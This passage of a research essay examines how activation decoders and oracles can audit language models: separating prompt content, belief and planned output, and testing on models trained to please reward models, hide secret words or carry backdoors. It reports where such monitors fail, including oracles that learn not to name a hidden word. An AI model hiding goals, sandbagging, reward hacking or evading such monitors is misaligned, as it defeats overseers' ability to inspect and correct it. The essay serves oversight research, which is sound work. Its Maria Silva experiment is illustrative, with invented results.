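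The two training methods also provide a test for a decoder. Both copies learned the documents and were trained on the 46 biases, but only one convincingly extended the behaviour to the other biases. A decoder that reports a wish to please reward models in both copies has probably recovered knowledge they share. If it reports the wish only in the copy that generalised, it has tracked a difference in the two copies' behaviour.

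The prediction also has to improve on what the auditor could work out without the decoder. To test this, she could give two forecasters a list of behaviours already observed, give only one of them the decoded goal, and compare their predictions of what the model does on new prompts. The audit of Haiku 3.5 provides little reason to expect an improvement, because access to the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to reward models. Knowing that a model's goal is to please reward models may not help the auditor much if she doesn't know which behaviours reward models are supposed to favour.

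As with planned outputs, an experimenter also needs to intervene on the decoded state. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in their explanations, they changed which numbers Opus 4.6 chose on a single toy prompt. To show that a decoder reads a lasting goal, the same kind of edit would have to change the model's choices on recipes, medical questions and computer code.

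A change across many prompts isn't enough to show that the decoder reads a goal. Minder and colleagues' steering also changed replies to unrelated prompts, by filling them with the subject of the fine-tuning. An intervention on a goal should change what the model chooses to do while leaving it able to discuss the same subjects. Weakening the decoded state is therefore a better test than strengthening it, because adding a vector for chocolate would put chocolate into recipes even if the model had no goal.

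Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible target for this test. One feature in a standard sparse autoencoder for Llama was active when their model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a common mechanism for these behaviours. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning.

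An experimenter could switch the feature off on prompts for all of these biases, including the five left out of training, and compare the effect with that of switching off other equally active features. If all the biased behaviours became rarer but the model could still recommend a film when asked, the feature would probably be part of what drives them. If only the decimal places disappeared, the feature would more likely reflect a single habit.

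## Designing one experiment that separates all three

A rigged tool's result put 492 in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt, but the model computed 491 and gave that as its answer. A decoder that returned "491" could have read either the model's belief or its planned output, because the two were the same. An experiment that separates prompt content, belief and planned output needs a case in which all three differ.

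This design is illustrative, and its results are invented. An experimenter fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on varied biographies of 600 invented people, including Maria Silva, who loves pizza. She also trains the model to reply with a table's dish whenever a message ends with that table's number, whatever the message asks. The dish for table 7 is soup. A table number at the start of a message has no effect. She then gives the fine-tuned model the message "An old blog gives Maria Silva's favourite food as sushi. What is Maria Silva's favourite food? Table 7".

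The prompt gives Maria's favourite food as sushi, training has taught the target model that it is pizza, and the rule makes the model answer soup. Before the model replies, the decoder receives the model's activations and three questions: which food the prompt gives as Maria's favourite, which food the model believes is her favourite, and which food the model will name in its reply.

All the answers come from a list of twelve foods, one for each of twelve tables. The experimenter shuffles the foods among the people so that the names give no clue, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA. Each message uses three different foods, and across the messages each food is equally often the blog's claim, the true favourite and the table's dish. This balance matters because decoders produce some words far more often than others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*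 (2026) reports that one target word, "book", appeared in 40 per cent of the explanations of models that were hiding some other word. The decoder therefore seemed unusually good at finding "book" in the model that was hiding it.

The table shows what different decoders would answer.

| Decoder | Food in the text | Food the model takes to be the favourite | Food in the coming reply |
|---|---|---|---|
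| Recovers only the text | Sushi | Sushi | Sushi |
| Recovers only the name and uses its own knowledge, starting from the original model | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Recovers only the name and uses its own knowledge, starting from a copy of the target | Pizza | Pizza | Pizza |
| Reads only the coming reply | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Reads all three | Sushi | Pizza | Soup |

A decoder that recovers only the text gets a third of the answers right. If the experimenter reported only the average, this score could be mistaken for some ability to read beliefs and plans. She should report each question separately and also count how often all three answers are right for the same person, which is never for this decoder. If it instead answered sushi to the first question and guessed two other foods for the remaining questions, it would get all three right about once in 110 messages.

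### Removing one source at a time

The experimenter first samples rollouts to confirm that the target nearly always replies "soup". She then removes each source in turn. A decoder that reads all three should answer as follows.

| Change | Food in the text | Food the model takes to be the favourite | Food in the coming reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sushi | Pizza | Soup |
| Delete the sentence about the blog | None | Pizza | Soup |
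| Use a copy that never learned about Maria | Sushi | Sushi, or no settled answer | Soup |
| Use a copy that never learned the table rule | Sushi | Pizza | Pizza |
| Move "Table 7" to the start of the message | Sushi | Pizza | Pizza |

The copy that never learned about Maria may believe the blog's claim that she likes sushi, since nothing it learned contradicts the blog. The copy without the table rule might also repeat that claim instead of answering "pizza". The experimenter therefore has to check what each copy does before marking the decoder's answer.

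Moving the table number is the best control for the planned output because it leaves the weights and the words unchanged. A decoder that had only learned to associate table 7 with soup would still output "soup", even though the target model was now about to write "pizza".

One weakness of removing a source is that almost any disturbance can make a correct answer disappear. The experimenter can therefore also use training to teach a copy of the model that Maria loves ramen and table 7 gets curry. The decoder should then answer ramen and curry, which it is unlikely to do by accident.

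These controls still don't show that the state the decoder read helps cause the reply. To test this, the experimenter can replace the activation at the last token with one from a copy of the message that ends in "Table 4". If the target then names the dish for table 4, the replacement activation contained something the target uses to choose its reply.

### Checking whether the prompt changed the model's belief

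The table of expected answers assumes that the target still believes Maria loves pizza after it has processed the blog's claim. Slocum and colleagues found that models often adopt false facts from a prompt, so the experimenter has to check this assumption. She asks the target an indirect question, such as which restaurant to book for Maria, once with the sentence about the blog and once without it. Both prompts leave out the table number so that the rule doesn't apply.

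Bazzani and Mossing used a similar comparison to find out whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question five times with the hint and five times without it. They kept a question only if at least four of the five answers agreed in each condition. If the model chose the hinted option with the hint and the correct one without it, they counted the answer as influenced by the hint. If it gave the same wrong answer with and without the hint, they counted the answer as not influenced. This gave them 438 questions of each kind, matched for difficulty.

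The same procedure would divide the invented people into two groups. If the target books a pizzeria for Maria both with and without the blog's claim, it has kept its belief. If it switches to a sushi bar when the claim is included, the prompt has changed its belief, and the correct answer to the second question becomes sushi.

The experimenter should keep both groups, because together they are a good test of whether the decoder reads beliefs. A decoder that reads beliefs should output the learned food for people in the first group and the blog's food for people in the second. A decoder that recovers the text would output the blog's food for everyone. One that detects what the target learned from the biographies, whether or not the target still accepts it, would output the learned food for everyone.

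Asking the decoder whether the blog had changed the model's belief would be simpler, but there is little evidence that decoders can answer such questions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, a language model tried to judge from an autoencoder's explanation whether the hint had influenced the answer. Its score did not change when they improved the autoencoder or trained it beyond the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and others, in which several activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

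### Choosing the decoder's weights, layers and tokens

The decoder should start from the original Qwen3-8B, before the experimenter teaches it anything about Maria or the tables, because a copy of the finished target could answer all three questions from the message and its own weights.

Instead of inventing people, the experimenter could use facts from after the decoder's training data ends, as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests. This would be closer to a real audit, but the experimenter would have less control over what the decoder could guess.

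A decoder that starts from the original model has to work on a target with different weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. It took verbalizers for four base models and applied them, without further training, to copies of those models that hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the explanations for 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

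The best layer may differ for the three questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen3-8B did best with activations from layer 22, about 62 per cent of the way through the model. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoder for the same model at layer 24, but found that for six secret words it worked better with activations from an earlier layer. The experimenter can train probes for each of the three foods at several layers, using 400 of the 600 people, and choose the layer where each food is easiest to find. She should fix these choices before testing the decoder on the other 200 people. The decoder needs to have been trained on activations from those layers.

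The position of the table number determines which tokens are useful. At the second "Silva", the message has not yet mentioned a table, so the target cannot yet determine that the table rule will apply. Recalling pizza is still useful at this point, which makes this token a good place to look for the target's belief. A decoder that answers "soup" at this token must be guessing.

The planned reply should be easiest to decode at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Bazzani and Mossing's explanations mentioned a secret word far more often at this marker than anywhere else, and averaging the activations over more tokens made the word harder to recover. Averaging did help when they decoded passages in which Qwen had made up a fact, because the signal was about equally strong throughout the passage. It stopped helping once the averaging window was longer than the passage.

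Answering questions about reasoning may require activations from many tokens. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course, its explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, the oracle matched a copy of Qwen3-8B that answered from the full text. More activations usually make it easier to reconstruct the text, but this is less of a problem in the Maria example because even a perfect reconstruction of the message would not reveal pizza or soup.

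### Wording the questions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their question-answering oracles' scores by about 10 points. In one test, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second wording supplies a possible explanation and needs only a yes or no answer, so the oracle's general tendency to agree or disagree could affect the score.

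Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle's yes/no answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. When they ranked the cases by the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no", the same oracle reached an AUC of 0.83. The order of the options can matter too. Donnelly and colleagues asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversed the two options and averaged the results.

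For Maria, the questions should not mention any food. Because the experimenter knows the twelve possible answers, she can have the decoder score each one instead of writing freely. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared these approaches on four oracles that had to find a secret word. Scoring a list of candidates was more accurate on every oracle and gave the best indication of which answers were right. When an oracle had to write freely, agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best indication. Asking the oracle to state its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

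The experimenter can combine several wordings in one score for each food $f$:

$$s(f) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\left[\log P(f \mid q_w, h) - \log P(f \mid q_w, h')\right]$$

Here $W$ is the number of wordings, $q_w$ is one wording of the question, $h$ is the activations from Maria's message, and $h'$ is the activations from an unrelated message. The subtraction removes the decoder's general preference for a food, so pizza does not get the highest score only because it is a popular answer. We take the food with the highest score as the decoder's answer.

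An auditor of a real model seldom has a list of possible answers, so she may have to rely on agreement between samples. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. In the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, it was right 94.3 per cent of the time, but these made up only 19.4 per cent of all cases.

### Comparing two methods on the same people

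The experimenter now compares the decoder with a text-only baseline on the second question, about which food the model believes is Maria's favourite. The baseline is the original Qwen3-8B, given the message and the question but no activations. Suppose the target kept its original belief about all 200 test people despite the blog's claims, and the results are as follows.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
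|---|---|---|
| Decoder right | 5 | 30 |
| Decoder wrong | 12 | 153 |

The decoder is right for 35 people (17.5 per cent) and the baseline for 17 (8.5 per cent), which is about what guessing from twelve foods would achieve. Because both methods answered about the same people, the experimenter can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 42 people for whom exactly one method was right. If the methods were equally good, each should win about half of these. With $b$ people for whom only the decoder was right and $c$ for whom only the baseline was, the test statistic is

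$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|30-12|-1)^2}{30+12} = \frac{289}{42} \approx 6.88$$

Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, used because the counts are whole numbers while the chi-squared distribution is continuous. With one degree of freedom, $p$ is about 0.009. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about nine times in a thousand. An exact binomial calculation, which is safer when the methods disagree about only a few people, gives a similar value of 0.008.

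Pairing matters most when some people are easy for both methods. Suppose both methods had been right for 90 people instead of 5, and the disagreements had stayed at 30 and 12. The scores would be 60 and 51 per cent, and McNemar's test would give the same result. A test that treated the two scores as if they came from different groups of people would give a $p$ of about 0.07, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude they had no good evidence of a difference.

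The gap is nine points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 15. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw similar shifts from rewording alone, so the experimenter has to choose the wordings in advance and use the same ones for both methods. Several wordings about Maria still count as one item, because the answers are not independent. If the experimenter tests all three questions, the threshold should be stricter, such as 0.05 divided by 3, or about 0.017. The result for the second question would still pass.

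The decoder may still be outperforming the baseline only by guessing better, so the experimenter should use the same test to compare the decoder's answers on activations from the target with those on activations from the copy that never learned about Maria.

### How to interpret a failure

If the decoder instead reports sushi correctly but does no better than chance on pizza, the target may not have recalled the fact while processing the message, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or token. The activation may also contain the fact in a form the decoder can't put into words.

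If a probe trained on 400 people can identify the favourite foods of the other 200 from the same activations, the decoder has missed information. If the probe also fails, the target model may still encode the fact in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

Changes in a decoder's scores during training can also help distinguish the three targets. Bazzani and Mossing found that some of their autoencoders' scores, including those for secret words, kept rising for most of the training, which suggests that the autoencoders were still learning to report information already in the activations. The scores for describing how the model solved maths problems rose early and then fell, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may contribute too little to reconstruction, so the autoencoder gradually replaces it with something more useful.

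Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to verbalize some of the information it holds, though they don't know how far this limits autoencoders. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

#### Oracles that stopped naming a concept

Training can also make a decoder lose the ability to report something. In July 2026, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* described experiments on copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. The researchers trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle trained on the model that hid "leaf" became worse at finding "leaf".

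The figures below are for models that give helpful hints about their word and whose fine-tuning included no ordinary conversation.

| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The loss was mostly specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracles trained on either word gave that word a low probability and the other a much higher one. Models that had learned to refuse requests for the word were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller for them.

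Probes inside the failing oracles still identified the hidden word from hint activations more than 90 per cent of the time (chance was 20 per cent). But when the researchers translated the final-layer activations of the oracle trained on "leaf" into a ranking of possible output tokens, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 in the oracle trained on the original model. Undoing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word.

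One possible explanation is that the trace of "leaf" was present in every training activation, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiments locate the problem in the path from the oracle's internal representation to its output, but they don't identify the exact mechanism.

The probes in the earlier results could have recognised the individual model instead of the hidden word, because each fine-tuned model hid only one word and examples from the same models appeared in both the training and test data. The design with Maria avoids this problem. A single target model learns about all 600 people, so a probe can't identify the favourite foods of new people by recognising the model.

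The results mean that an auditor should take both the decoder's starting weights and its training activations from the original model, if it is available. If she has only the suspect model, she could test the same training on a model with a known secret to see whether it causes a blind spot.

### What better training has achieved

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve oracles by changing the training data. Their conference abstract names two principles, solvability and targetedness. A training question is solvable if the activations plausibly contain the answer, and targeted if the oracle can't get the answer through text inversion.

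To write such questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought by the target model. Sonnet split it into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The oracle had to answer that question from the target model's activations on the first part. This is closer to a test of planned output than Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts. But each answer comes from a single continuation, and nobody ran further rollouts to check whether the model's state had already determined the answer. The oracle may therefore be able to answer some of the questions by guessing.

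They also replaced web pages with the target model's own writing in the text-prediction task, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength at which they added activations to the oracle. They measured the results on AObench, their set of eleven tests, with scores adjusted for chance. The tests include naming a secret word, predicting the answer a model would give if stopped partway through its reasoning, and detecting sycophancy. Another test supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answer changes.

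| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with text prediction on the model's own writing | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions and answers | 0.310 |
| All the changes together | 0.435 |

The new questions made the largest difference of any single change. With all the changes, a score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent, and a chance-adjusted score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues caution that language models graded many of the answers and that these grades were noisy. The full paper reports a gain of about 0.05 on AObench from using several layers, but the conference abstract reports no substantial improvement on later tests.

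Several other attempts failed. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Direct preference optimisation was unstable and often made the oracles give nearly the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning improved some scores and lowered others, partly because the language model that supplied the rewards couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

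The most important negative result is also the least certain. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the target model on the same task, but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, and they point out that such a copy could compute the same activations itself. If the result were confirmed, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains or help audit a model with different weights, but they would be no better than the text-only copy for monitoring.

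Methods that use the text also did better in a later comparison. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested ways of detecting misbehaviour such as sycophancy and reward hacking in Qwen3.6-27B. An activation oracle reached an average AUC of 0.796, while a more capable model given only the transcript reached 0.828. The best method, at 0.907, trained the target to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, with access to the whole conversation. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that sharing the target's weights helped, although differences between the model families may also have contributed.
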